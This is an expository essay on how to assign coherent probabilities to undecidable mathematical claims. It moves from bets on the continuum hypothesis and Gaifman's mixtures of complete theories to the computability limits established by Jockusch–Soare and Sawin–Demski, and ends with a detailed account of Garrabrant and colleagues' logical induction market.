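No calculation could settle a bet on CH in either direction, unlike a bet on a digit of pi or on whether a program halts. The most anyone could wait for is an axiom that set theorists generally accept and that implies CH or its negation.

A bet on CH would in practice be a bet on which axioms set theorists will accept. Someone might give a 6% chance that by 2100 they will accept an axiom that implies CH, 4% that they will accept one that implies its negation, and 90% that they will do neither. Woodin, Hamkins and Feferman could all agree on those figures and still disagree about what acceptance would show. For Woodin, it would be good evidence of a truth that was there all along. Hamkins expects that set theorists will never accept either kind of axiom. On Feferman's view, a new axiom would replace a vague question with a clearer one, so a bet on the original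 question would have no winner. *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH*, a reply on the mailing list where Feferman's post appeared, concludes that we would then be deluding ourselves if we claimed to have settled "the" continuum hypothesis.

Suppose an infallible judge can tell us whether the continuum hypothesis (CH) is definitely true, definitely false or indeterminate, and our credences in these are 20%, 10% and 70%. The fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if CH is true still depends on what the ticket pays if CH is indeterminate.

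| If CH is indeterminate | Fair price for CH | Fair price for its denial |
|---|---|---|
| neither ticket pays | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| buyers get their money back | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| each ticket pays 50 cents | 55 cents | 45 cents |

The second row gives conditional credences, since 20/30 is the credence that CH is true given that it has an answer. These credences don't measure how likely CH is to have an answer, and if we were certain it had none, we would have no basis for calculating them. In the third row, the values of both tickets approach 50 cents as we become more confident that CH is indeterminate.

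### Zero, one half or neither

Hartry Field defends the first row in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), which proposes that our credence in a claim should be the probability that it is *determinately* true. With the figures above, this gives 20% to CH and 10% to its denial, but 100% to "CH or not CH", because ordinary logic guarantees it. The first two add up to only 30%, and the missing 70% measures how far we regard the question as indeterminate.

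Field's credences violate the third probability axiom, since CH and its denial exclude each other but the credence in "one or the other" isn't the sum of the credences in each. The sure-loss argument doesn't apply to them, however, because under the first contract neither ticket pays if CH is indeterminate.

A set theorist whose credences in CH and its negation add up to 1 has a reason to look for evidence about which is true. One who gives both a credence of 0 will think that looking for evidence is misguided, and will develop both set theories with CH and set theories with its negation. They may prefer one for its usefulness or beauty, or use different ones for different purposes.

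A credence of 0 in both still looks odd, and Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, show how hard it is to avoid. They start from a modest principle that if you are certain of A, you should be certain that A is determinate. It would be strange to bet at any odds on a claim that you thought might have no definite truth value. Then:

1. Suppose you learned A. You would be certain of A, and so, by the principle, certain that A is determinate.
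2. Your conditional credence that A is determinately true, given A, is therefore 1.
3. It follows that your credence that A is determinately true must be at least as high as your credence in A.
4. If you are already certain that A is indeterminate, your credence that it is determinately true is 0. So your credence in A must be 0 too.

Santorio and Williams find this conclusion implausible as a general rule. On one view of time, for example, it is still indeterminate whether you will catch your train this afternoon, but your credence that you will catch it shouldn't be 0. They consider several ways to avoid the conclusion, including the possibility that nobody can learn a claim without also learning that it is determinate. If so, step 1 describes someone who has learned more than A, and nothing follows about the original credence in A.

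This way out is fairly natural for CH. Nobody could learn that CH is true while leaving open whether it has a truth value, because they could learn it only from an axiom that gave it one. Someone who is sure that CH is indeterminate could therefore still have a credence of one half in it, but it is hard to see why they should choose that number. If CH is false, there could be ℵ₂ real numbers, or ℵ₃, or ℵ₁₇, or any of infinitely many other sizes, and someone with no reason to favour any size wouldn't give half their confidence to ℵ₁. For someone who is certain that there is no fact of the matter, it makes more sense either to reject both CH and its denial, as Field does, or not to assign them credences. Someone who is unsure whether there is a fact does need probabilities, starting with the probability that CH has an answer.

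## A probability for every sentence of arithmetic

There may be no fact about whether the continuum hypothesis is true. Few people have the same worry about sentences of arithmetic, because they concern only whole numbers. An ideal reasoner might therefore have a credence in every arithmetical sentence, from digits of pi to Antihydra and the consistency of ZF, all coherent with PA. Such sets of credences exist, but no program can calculate one, and a reasoner can be coherent while being certain about every sentence.

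### Mixtures of complete theories

For the machine Z, we built coherent credences by weighting two models, one in which Z never halts and one in which it does. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that all coherent credences are similarly a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories. Each theory includes the theorems of PA and, for every sentence, contains either that sentence or its negation. In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended this approach to languages with infinitely long sentences.

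A branching tree shows the connection:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic. At each sentence the tree forks, with one branch accepting the sentence and the other accepting its denial.
2. Weight each branch by the credence that everything it accepts is true. If the credence in A is 70% and the credence in "A and B" is 50%, the branch for A has weight 70%, and it splits into 50% for B and 20% for the denial of B.
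3. Coherence guarantees that the two parts always add up to the branch they came from, and that any branch that contradicts PA has weight 0.
4. An infinite path through the tree accepts or rejects every sentence. A standard theorem turns the weights of the branches into probabilities for sets of paths, and the paths that contradict PA have a total probability of 0.
5. The credence in a sentence is the probability that a random path accepts it.

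The reverse also holds, for the same reason as with Z's two models: any probabilities over complete consistent extensions of PA give coherent credences.

Each complete consistent theory consists of the sentences that are true in some model of PA, so Yuan describes this kind of doubt as uncertainty about which model is the "true" natural numbers. A reasoner who comes to believe that PA is consistent discards the models in which that is false and scales up the weights of the rest. But the 87,653rd digit of pi is the same in every model, so no mixture of models can represent doubt about it.

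### Drawing axioms at random

There are infinitely many mixtures to choose from. Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed one in 2012 that builds theories out of random sentences. The original version starts with no axioms, but we can also start it from PA:

1. Draw a sentence at random, symbol by symbol, in a way that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Add it to the theory unless it contradicts what is already there.
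3. Repeat forever.

A sentence's credence is the probability that it ends up in the theory. Every sentence keeps coming up, so it is eventually added unless the theory already contradicts it. The theorems of PA are always added, so they have credence 1. For any other sentence, either it or its negation is added, but never both. Each run therefore builds a complete, consistent theory, and the credences are a mixture of the kind Gaifman described.

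The numbers depend heavily on notation. In Jeremy Hahn's restatement of the process, the probability of drawing a sentence halves with each extra unit of length. If "Z never halts" is one unit longer than "Z halts", and no other sentence in the draw has consequences for Z, the process is twice as likely to draw "Z halts" first, and the credence that ZF is inconsistent is 2/3. In a language where "Z never halts" is one unit shorter than "Z halts", the credence would be 1/3. A realistic draw would include many other sentences with consequences for Z, which would only make the effect of notation harder to trace.

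No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can always determine whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski approximates the step by sampling. The program builds one theory after another and searches each for contradictions, with a longer time limit every time. Samples with undetected contradictions become rarer, and the proportion of samples that contain a given sentence approaches the right credence, but the program's output doesn't show how close that proportion is.

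*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later variant by Sam Eisenstat. The variant screens out only contradictions that depend on words like "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always detect, and then updates by Bayes' theorem as proofs arrive. Its credences also converge to coherent ones, and nobody can keep them oscillating by choosing which theorems to prove next.

### Why hedging is as hard as choosing

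We already know that no program can compute coherent credences, because of the program R that looks up the credence that it will halt and then does the opposite. This may still seem surprising for a mixture. It is easier to give the odds on a coin than to call the toss, so we might expect a mixture of theories to be easier to compute than any single theory in it. In fact, a program that computed the mixture could also pick out one of the theories:

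1. Suppose a program computes coherent credences as accurately as we like. Go through the list of sentences, accepting either each sentence or its denial.
2. At each point, the sentences accepted so far have a joint credence above some known positive number q. The next sentence splits that credence into two parts, so at least one part is above q/3.
3. Compute both parts more and more accurately until one of them is definitely above q/3, and accept that side. (Looking for the larger part might take forever, because the two could be exactly equal.)
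4. The accepted sentences always have a positive joint credence, so they never contradict PA. The program has therefore computed a complete consistent extension of PA.
5. No program can do that. Like R, another program could look up the theory's verdict on itself and do the opposite, and the theory would then contradict PA.

A random process can't produce such a theory either, unless it has help. Demski's process seems to do this on every run, but only because step 2 assumes an infallible check for contradictions. In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that an ordinary program that tosses coins has probability zero of producing a complete consistent extension of PA. Here is one way to see why:

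1. Suppose the probability were positive. Then there would be some finite series of tosses after which the program had more than a 90% chance of success. Build those tosses into the program.
2. To judge a sentence, work through the possible series of further tosses until those that accept it have a total probability above 40%, or those that reject it do. One of these must happen, since more than 90% lead to a complete theory.
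3. If PA proves the sentence, less than 10% can reject it, so this method accepts it. In the same way, it rejects every sentence that PA refutes.
4. The method no longer tosses any coins. Its verdicts on independent sentences may not fit together, but it always gives an answer, and it is right about everything that PA settles. A program that consults it about itself and does the opposite shows that this is impossible.

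Leonid Levin later strengthened the result by showing that every complete consistent extension of PA contains an infinite amount of information about the halting problem, and that no combination of computation and coin tossing can create that much information about it.

### A reasoner who ends up certain of everything

A limit reasoner can do better by trial and error. It goes through the list of sentences and accepts each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted. Since it can't always tell whether there is a contradiction, it accepts a sentence provisionally until its search finds one, and revises its later verdicts whenever an earlier one changes. The first verdict can change only once. The first ten verdicts, taken together, can change at most 1,023 times, like the first ten bits of Ω, so every verdict eventually settles.

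The reasoner ends up with a complete consistent theory, in which every credence is 1 or 0. These credences are coherent, so coherence never requires a credence between 0 and 1, even in an independent sentence. An oracle reasoner can build the same theory without revisions, because whether a finite set of sentences contradicts PA is a halting question.

The final theory depends on the order of the list. Suppose "Z halts" comes first. If ZF is consistent, PA can't refute this sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain that Z halts even though Z runs forever.

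Changing the order can avoid this mistake, but no order avoids every mistake. To prove this, let λ be the sentence "the reasoner's verdict on λ settles on 'reject'". This is a sentence of arithmetic, because a program produces the verdicts and a sentence can refer to itself as Gödel's does. If the verdict settles on "reject", λ is true but the reasoner is certain that it is false. If the verdict settles on "accept", λ is false but the reasoner is certain that it is true.

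The general reason is Tarski's theorem, which holds for arithmetic as well as for ZF. No formula can pick out exactly the true sentences, because we could use such a formula to write a sentence that was true only when it wasn't true, and false only when it was. But a formula can describe the verdicts any limit reasoner settles on, so those verdicts can't match the truth exactly. A limit reasoner who ends up certain whether each sentence is true or false must therefore be wrong about some of them.

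This reasoner satisfies the probability axioms, but it seems wrong for it to be certain without any proof. Garrabrant and colleagues list "non-dogmatism" among the requirements for good reasoning about mathematics, and trace the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Non-dogmatism forbids credences that stay at 1 or 0 in sentences that have no proof or disproof. One reason for the rule is that Bayes' theorem can never move a credence away from 1 or 0, so the reasoner could not revise its credence even if a trustworthy oracle told it that Z never halts.

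Demski's credences obey the rule, because any sentence consistent with PA has some chance of coming up first. So a deductively closed reasoner who uses them does need probabilities for independent sentences, but because of non-dogmatism rather than coherence.

A stronger version of the rule covers infinite lists of axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues ask that, for any consistent theory whose axioms a machine can list, the joint credence in the axioms stay above some positive number, however many are included. Someone who gave each new axiom a 90% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, would break this rule, because their joint credence would be about 0.003% for the first hundred axioms and would keep falling towards 0.

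### From every instance to the general claim

A non-dogmatic reasoner with PA's axioms is certain, for each n, that Z hasn't halted after n steps, yet it isn't certain that Z never halts. Gaifman proposed a condition that rules this out by requiring the credence in "every number has property F" to equal the limit, as k grows, of the credence in "0, 1, 2, … and k all have F". *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that if the language names every object and we consider only structures made up of those objects, the condition follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

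Gaifman's condition makes it possible to learn a general rule from observations. Suppose we give 20% to the claim that every ball in an endless series is red. Under the condition, our credence that the first k balls are all red falls towards 20% as k grows. After we see k red balls, our credence in the general claim is 20% divided by that credence, so it rises towards certainty. Without the condition, the credence that the first k balls are red might level off at 50%, and then no number of red balls could raise the general claim above 40%. The other 60% would go to the strange possibility that every ball with an ordinary number is red and yet some ball isn't.

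In arithmetic, the effect is much stronger:

1. If a program never halts, PA proves for each n that it hasn't halted after n steps. All these credences are 1, so by Gaifman's condition the credence that it never halts is also 1.
2. If a program does halt, PA proves it. The reasoner is therefore certain of every true Σ1 and Π1 sentence.
3. If a program halts on every input, the reasoner is certain of this for each input, and so for all of them together. If it runs forever on some input, the reasoner is certain of that. All Π2 sentences therefore get the right answer too.
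4. We can continue in this way through sentences of any complexity.

Only one distribution meets the condition. It assigns 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, so a reasoner with these credences has no use for probabilities in arithmetic. But by Tarski's theorem, no limit reasoner can arrive at them.

Gaifman and Snir (1982) assumed this kind of certainty. All their distributions assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, as noted in a comment on *Some MIRI workshop stuff*. The uncertainty concerns extra vocabulary, such as a symbol for an unknown series of coin tosses, and one of their aims was to explain what makes such a series random.

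In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues apply similar ideas to a richer language. They want probabilities that fit what the reasoner already knows, agree with ordinary deduction when everything is certain, and allow examples to confirm general claims. Following the nineteenth-century thinker Antoine Augustin Cournot, they also assume that an event with probability 0 won't happen, so anything possible should have a positive probability.

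In its strongest form, Cournot's principle conflicts with Gaifman's condition. If ZF is consistent, "Z halts" is true in some models of PA, so the strong principle requires a positive credence for it, but Gaifman's condition requires 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker principle, which roughly ignores models that depend on objects the language can't name. They prove that probabilities with all the properties they want exist, and give explicit constructions. But Garrabrant and colleagues object that no computable process can approximate these probabilities.

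### Certainty about every program that never halts

A natural compromise is to ask for Gaifman's result only in the simplest case, from a computable reasoner whose credence approaches 1 for every true Π1 sentence. It would eventually become convinced that ZF is consistent, and so is every other consistent theory with machine-checkable proofs. But according to *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski found in 2013 that under some plausible coherence conditions, such a reasoner must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

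We need only modest assumptions about coherence to see how this happens. Suppose that when the credence in X approaches 1, the credence in anything X provably implies also approaches 1, and the credence in the denial of X approaches 0. Let G be the sentence "the credence in G is below 1% at infinitely many stages". G is a Π2 sentence because it amounts to the claim that a search for another such stage succeeds no matter how late it starts.

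1. Suppose G is false. Then there is a stage m after which the credence in G never falls below 1%.
2. "After stage m, the credence in G never falls below 1%" is then a true Π1 sentence, so the credence in it approaches 1.
3. That sentence implies that G is false, so the credence in G approaches 0. This contradicts step 1.
4. So G is true, and its credence falls below 1% infinitely often. If the credence settles at all, it settles at 1% or lower.

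The same argument works with one in a million in place of 1%. The probability that the process assigns to each true Π1 sentence approaches 1, but it gives some true sentences one level up a probability close to 0.

If we also require the credence in every sentence to settle, and the final credences to be fully coherent, no such process exists. Suppose there were one. A machine with a halting oracle could compute the final credences as accurately as we liked, because "this credence will move by more than 1% after stage t" is a halting question. By following branches with positive credence, as before, it could compute a complete consistent theory that contained every true Π1 sentence. An oracle machine could then compute what this theory implies the machine will do, and do the opposite. But the theory contains every oracle answer the machine uses, so it would also imply what the machine actually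 does, and would therefore be inconsistent.

A limit reasoner with coherent final credences must therefore stay less than certain that some program never halts, even though it never does. If the reasoner ends up certain whether each sentence is true or false, it will be certain that some program halts when that program actually runs forever.

So we have to give up at least one of these aims. Demski's credences are coherent and a program can approximate them, but they never reach certainty about an independent Π1 sentence. Gaifman's condition gives certainty about all the true ones, but then no program can approximate the credences. We could also relax coherence for sentences above the Π1 level by letting the credences in a sentence and its denial add up to less than 1. The sure-loss argument has less force for such sentences, because bets on them may never pay out. But this gives up much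 of the original aim of having a probability for every sentence.

### What can we ask of a computable reasoner?

Hilary Putnam found a similar obstacle in 1963 for predicting observations. For any computable method that gives a credence for the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can write a program that runs the method and always prints the bit with the lower credence. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it, so no computable method can learn every computable sequence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that does learn them all. It gives each sequence roughly the probability that a universal machine fed random bits, much as in the definition of Ω, prints that sequence, so sequences with short programs get more weight. By Putnam's argument, no program can compute this prior. Its predictions also depend at first on the choice of universal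 machine. The main defence is that they converge as data accumulate, but Neth (2022) adds, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, that computable approximations to the prior don't always converge with one another.

Some philosophers conclude that uncomputable standards are wrong for finite reasoners. Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, finds something unsatisfactory about an account of rationality that requires people or machines to solve the halting problem. Belot examines the principle that someone who knows the objective chances should have matching credences, using infinite sequences of 0s and 1s as simple possible worlds. No computable prior satisfies this principle under any of five simple theories of chance, including one that identifies the chance of a 0 with its long-run frequency.

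In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild turns this into a general test. If no computable agent could meet a requirement, even with unlimited time and memory, it isn't a requirement on real agents. By that test, nobody is required to be coherent about all of arithmetic. Jennifer Carr has defended ideal standards by arguing that it is a matter of convention which limitations excuse people, such as poor memory, and which don't, such as bias. Lopez-Wild avoids part of this objection by drawing the same line for everyone, at what a Turing machine can do.

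The test also has positive consequences. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether probabilities must add up over infinitely many exclusive possibilities or only over finitely many. Under the weaker rule, a person could give probability 0 to each ticket in an infinite lottery and still be certain that one will win. Lopez-Wild proves that, in a wide class of settings, no computable probability measure behaves like this, so a computable reasoner obeys the stronger rule automatically.

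The result doesn't imply Gaifman's condition, though the two may look alike. Demski's mixture obeys the stronger rule when we add up the probabilities of sets of complete theories, but it violates Gaifman's condition because some of those theories contain "Z halts" along with "Z hasn't halted after n steps" for every n.

Lopez-Wild's test leaves open a weaker requirement that a computable reasoner can satisfy, which is that its credences approach coherent ones in the long run. On its own, this requirement is very easy to meet. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a program could give a theorem any credence until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

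Garrabrant and colleagues also constrain the credences a reasoner holds before it finds a proof. Suppose a slow program f takes a number n and prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. It can't print both, so the credences in "f prints 0 on n" and "f prints 1 on n" should add up to no more than 1, even if nobody has had time to run f on n. The reasoner's credences must come to respect any pattern of this kind that a fast program can identify, even when the proofs of the individual cases are extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computable process that meets this requirement and whose credences still converge to coherent ones.

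## A computable reasoner that prices every sentence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their process logical induction. As in the sure-loss argument, the credence in a sentence is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices change from day to day as proofs arrive, and a reasoner is good if no fast program can exploit its prices forever.

### A market in sentences

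On day n, a slow theorem-lister publishes every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner then posts its prices and must buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. Each trader is a program that must work out its orders for day n within a number of steps given by a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's.

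To say whether a trader is winning, we need a value for shares in sentences that nobody has settled. Consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Call these the open assignments. Under each of them, a trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. The trader exploits the prices if two things hold:

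- There is a fixed sum, such as $5, and the trader never loses more than this under any assignment that is open at the time.
- For any amount of profit, however large, there is a day on which some open assignment gives the trader more than that.

Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. A logical inductor is any computable process whose prices satisfy this criterion.

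Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for "1+1=2", and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares by then, which is the most it could have lost. From then on it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the prices.

By the ordinary sure-loss argument, a reasoner is irrational if it sells even one theorem at too low a price. The new criterion allows any finite loss. It also allows losses to a trader that needs too much computing time to find its bets, so a reasoner that hasn't yet calculated a particular digit of pi can still satisfy it.

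### A trader that profits from a pattern

Suppose f is a slow program that always prints an even number. PA can't prove that f does this for every input, but for each particular n it can prove that f(n) is even, with a proof that traces f's computation. Suppose the proof for input n appears on day 10^n, and the reasoner prices "f(n) is even" at 50 cents until then.

1. On day 1 a trader buys a share in "f(1) is even" for 50 cents.
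2. On day 10 the proof appears, and the share is worth $1. The trader then buys a share in "f(2) is even".
3. On day 100 that share is worth $1 too, and the trader buys a share in "f(3) is even".
4. By day 10^k the trader has made k × 50 cents. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than 50 cents.

The profit takes until day 10^200 to reach $100, but it has no upper limit, and the criterion sets no deadline. A reasoner who ignores the pattern is therefore not a logical inductor.

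The general theorem covers any list of theorems whose nth member a program can write out in polynomial time. A logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. In the example, the price of "f(n) is even" on day n approaches $1, although the proof won't appear until day 10^n. If every sentence on the list is refutable, the prices approach $0 in the same way.

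The proof uses much the same trader. If the price on day n were below 99 cents infinitely often, the trader could buy one share at a time on those days and gain at least a cent on each. Before buying another share, it has to confirm that the last one has been settled, but checking the published theorems may take longer than its time limit allows. So it limits the number of steps it spends on the check each day, raising the limit over time, and treats the share as unsettled until a check succeeds. This delays its profits, but they still grow without bound.

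Some patterns are only statistical. Suppose a tenth of the sentences on a list are true, and no quick method, even one that uses the market prices, can select a subset with a different proportion of true sentences. If the reasoner kept charging 7 cents, a trader could buy at that price and gain 3 cents a share on average, so the price on day n has to approach 10 cents. A logical inductor arrives at 10% for distant digits of pi in this way, if those digits are hard to predict.

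Even sensible prices can have a bad record. A billion sentences might all be true if one very distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Before anyone can calculate the digit, 50% is a reasonable credence for each, yet either all of them will be true or none will. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a conditional result on calibration. If the price is close to 80% infinitely often on a quickly written list of sentences that PA settles, the proportion of truths among the sentences priced near 80% converges to about 80%, provided it converges at all.

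### Finding the prices

The reasoner has to choose prices before it knows what the traders will do, and what they do depends on the prices. To make this possible, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader can't switch from buying to selling at some price without passing through a point where it does neither. (This also matters for sentences about the prices themselves.)

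Suppose two traders trade shares in one sentence at a price of p dollars. One orders 0.8 − p shares and the other orders 2 × (0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero when p is 0.6. At that price, one trader buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so the reasoner can't lose anything to the pair. If the pair's combined order were still positive at $1, the reasoner could charge $1, and the pair couldn't profit because a share is worth at most $1.

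To price many sentences at once, we can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point. Each point of the cube is a list of prices, one for each sentence. The map raises the prices of sentences the traders want to buy on balance and lowers the prices of those they want to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the traders on balance buy only sentences priced at $1 and sell only sentences priced at $0.

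The algorithm combines this with a list of all the traders:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program produces a valid order within its limit, that is the trader's order for the day. Otherwise it doesn't trade.
2. Make copies of each trader with maximum losses of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders whenever they might take it past its maximum.
3. Merge all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader number k with a maximum loss of b dollars trades at 2^−(k+b) of its normal size, and joins on day k.
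4. On day n, search through possible lists of prices until one turns up at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars under any assignment. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds.

The merged trader can therefore gain less than $1. If some trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would have a high enough maximum loss to trade without restriction, and its gains would have no limit even with its trades scaled down. All the other copies together could lose at most $2, because the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2. The merged trader's gains would then have no limit either, which is impossible, so no trader exploits the prices.

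The reasoner can defeat all these traders because it uses far more computing time than any of them. But each day's work ends after finitely many steps, so the whole process is computable.

### Where the prices settle

The price of every sentence converges. If some price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader has to keep its stake fixed, because if it bought ten shares in one cycle, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after, its possible losses would have no limit and its profits wouldn't count under the criterion.

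The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose PA proves that A and B can't both be true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 60. A trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents and buy one share of "A or B" for 60. The payouts cancel whether A, B or neither is true, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can do the same the next day.

For an independent sentence, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The limit reasoner with a complete theory lacked this non-dogmatism. Logical inductors also satisfy the stronger rule about infinite lists of axioms. For example, if PA is consistent, a logical inductor that starts from the rules of logic alone assigns a positive probability to all the axioms of PA being true. Solomonoff's prior, applied to a list of verdicts on arithmetical sentences, can't do as well, because coin tosses have probability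 zero of producing a complete consistent extension of PA.

### Programs that halt and programs that run forever

The theorem about lists of theorems has direct consequences for halting. In the table, a program can quickly write out the text of the nth program on the list, though the nth program may itself run very slowly.

| Programs on the list | Claim priced on day n | The price approaches |
|---|---|---|
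| all of them halt | the nth program halts | 1 |
| PA proves of each that it never halts | the nth program halts | 0 |
| none halts, whether or not PA can prove it | the nth program halts within f(n) steps, for any computable f | 0 |

If a program halts, PA proves that it does, so the sentences in the first row are all theorems. A finite run refutes each claim in the last row. The reasoner doesn't have to carry out the run or compute f(n), because it can write the claim using the definition of f. If f(n) = 10↑↑n, a tower of n tens, a short sentence can describe a run too long for anyone to simulate.

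The program N never halts, but PA can't prove this. The price of "N halts" converges to a value above 0, so the reasoner never becomes certain that N runs forever. But the price on day n of "N halts within 10↑↑n steps" approaches 0, as it does with any computable function of n in place of 10↑↑n. The reasoner therefore stops expecting N to halt within any time bound it can compute.

This improves on the earlier rule, which gave "never halts" the same credence, (n+1)/(n+2), for every program still running after n steps. Given a list of programs that count to larger and larger numbers and a list of programs that provably never halt, a logical inductor must eventually distinguish the two long before the counting ends.

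It still isn't a halting test. The first two rows apply only to lists in which every program behaves the same way, and the input doesn't indicate whether a list is of this kind. The price may also be badly wrong on any particular day.

### Why "PA is consistent" stays below 1

A search for a contradiction in PA is a program of the same kind as N. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true for any other consistent theory with machine-checkable axioms. So if ZFC is consistent, a reasoner that knows only the theorems of PA can come to trust that no proof of a contradiction in ZFC has f(n) or fewer symbols.

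A reasoner could trust every consistent theory by assuming that all theories are consistent until a contradiction turns up, but a logical inductor must also recognise inconsistent ones. If a program can quickly list theories that are all inconsistent, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have appeared by then.

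"PA is consistent" covers proofs of every length at once, and its price doesn't approach 1. Here is a trader that would exploit the prices if it did:

1. The trader starts with $1 and watches the price of "PA is inconsistent". It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on.
2. The shares cost less than 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, so the trader can never lose more than $1.
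3. If PA is consistent, it can't refute "PA is inconsistent", by Gödel's second theorem. So on every day there is an open assignment that makes the sentence true and each of these shares worth $1.
4. After ten purchases the trader has spent less than $1 on shares that are worth $10 under that assignment. If the price fell towards 0, the trader would go on buying, and this value would have no limit.
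5. No trader exploits the prices, so the price of "PA is inconsistent" settles above 0, and that of "PA is consistent" settles below 1.

More time doesn't help, because it only adds more theorems of PA, and none of them rules out the assignments that step 3 relies on. Suppose the price settles at 90 cents. For any given length, the reasoner's credence that PA has no contradiction of that length or shorter still approaches 1. The remaining 10% is credence in a contradiction longer than every ordinary number, like the proof with a non-standard number of lines in the model where Z halts. This violates Gaifman's condition, and by Sawin and Demski's theorem, a computable reasoner of this type can't avoid a failure of this kind.

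The 90 cents was only an example, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the price to be high. So logical induction can explain why people should expect any given search for a contradiction in PA to fail, but not why they should be nearly certain that PA is consistent.

A reasoner who trusts PA for other reasons can add PA's consistency as an axiom. The new price of a sentence A is the old price of "A and PA is consistent" divided by the old price of "PA is consistent". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is again a logical inductor, now for the stronger theory. The price of the stronger theory's own consistency then settles below 1 for the same reason as before.

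### No timetable

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the process would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any day in a person's lifetime, and we can't use it to decide what credence to have today that Antihydra halts.

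We might hope to add a timetable, such as a program that takes a theorem and calculates a day after which its price will always be above 99 cents. No such program can exist for all theorems and all levels of accuracy:

1. Suppose a program takes any sentence A and any whole number b, and calculates a day. If A is a theorem of PA, its price is always above 1 − 1/b after that day.
2. To find out whether A is a theorem, search for a proof. At the same time, look for a number b and a day after the calculated one on which the price of A is 1 − 1/b or less.
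3. If A is a theorem, the search finds a proof, and the other search finds nothing.
4. If A isn't a theorem, its price settles below 1. For a large enough b, it will be below 1 − 1/b on some day after the calculated one.
5. One of the searches therefore always succeeds, which gives us a mechanical test for the theorems of PA. Church and Turing showed that there is none.

The argument uses only two facts about the prices: they approach 1 for theorems and settle below 1 for everything else. Any computable reasoner whose prices have both properties has the same defect, including the program that approximates Demski's random theories. The lack of a general timetable is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of these rivals. It doesn't rule out useful guarantees for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how much extra computing time faster convergence would require.

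"Logical Induction" doesn't present its algorithm as a practical tool. The algorithm searches price lists by brute force, and users can't direct it to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The paper compares it to Solomonoff's prior, which shares with practical methods the basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to those that do well.

### What fixes the price of an independent sentence?

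In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that a share in a sentence pays a dollar if and when someone proves it. If payments were all that mattered, a share in an independent sentence would be worthless, and so would a share in its denial, because neither can be proved. A trader could sell both at any price and never owe anything, so payments alone don't explain why the two prices should add up to a dollar.

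Prices must respect the logical relations between undecidable sentences because the criterion depends on what shares are worth under the open assignments, whether or not anyone ever pays. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of them is true in every open assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5 without learning which sentence is true, even though neither bet will ever be paid out.

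Logical relations therefore constrain the prices of independent sentences relative to one another. For example, the price of "PA is consistent" can't settle below that of "ZF is consistent", because PA can prove that the second implies the first. But coherence still allows any credence in an independent sentence, as we saw with Z.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a sentence's price that depends on its simplicity. If the shortest program that prints a sentence has k bits, and PA doesn't refute the sentence, its price settles at or above C × 2^−k, where C is a positive constant. A similar bound keeps the price of an unprovable sentence away from 1. For a sentence that takes 100 bits, 2^−100 is about 10^−30, so these bounds exclude hardly any prices.

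Within these limits, the price depends on details of the algorithm. Traders early in the list get more weight than later ones, and the search accepts the first set of prices that is good enough, so changing the order of the traders or the order of the search can change the prices. The choice of polynomial time limits is partly a matter of convenience. The construction also works with traders whose time limits grow only in proportion to n, though the resulting prices would have to fit fewer patterns.

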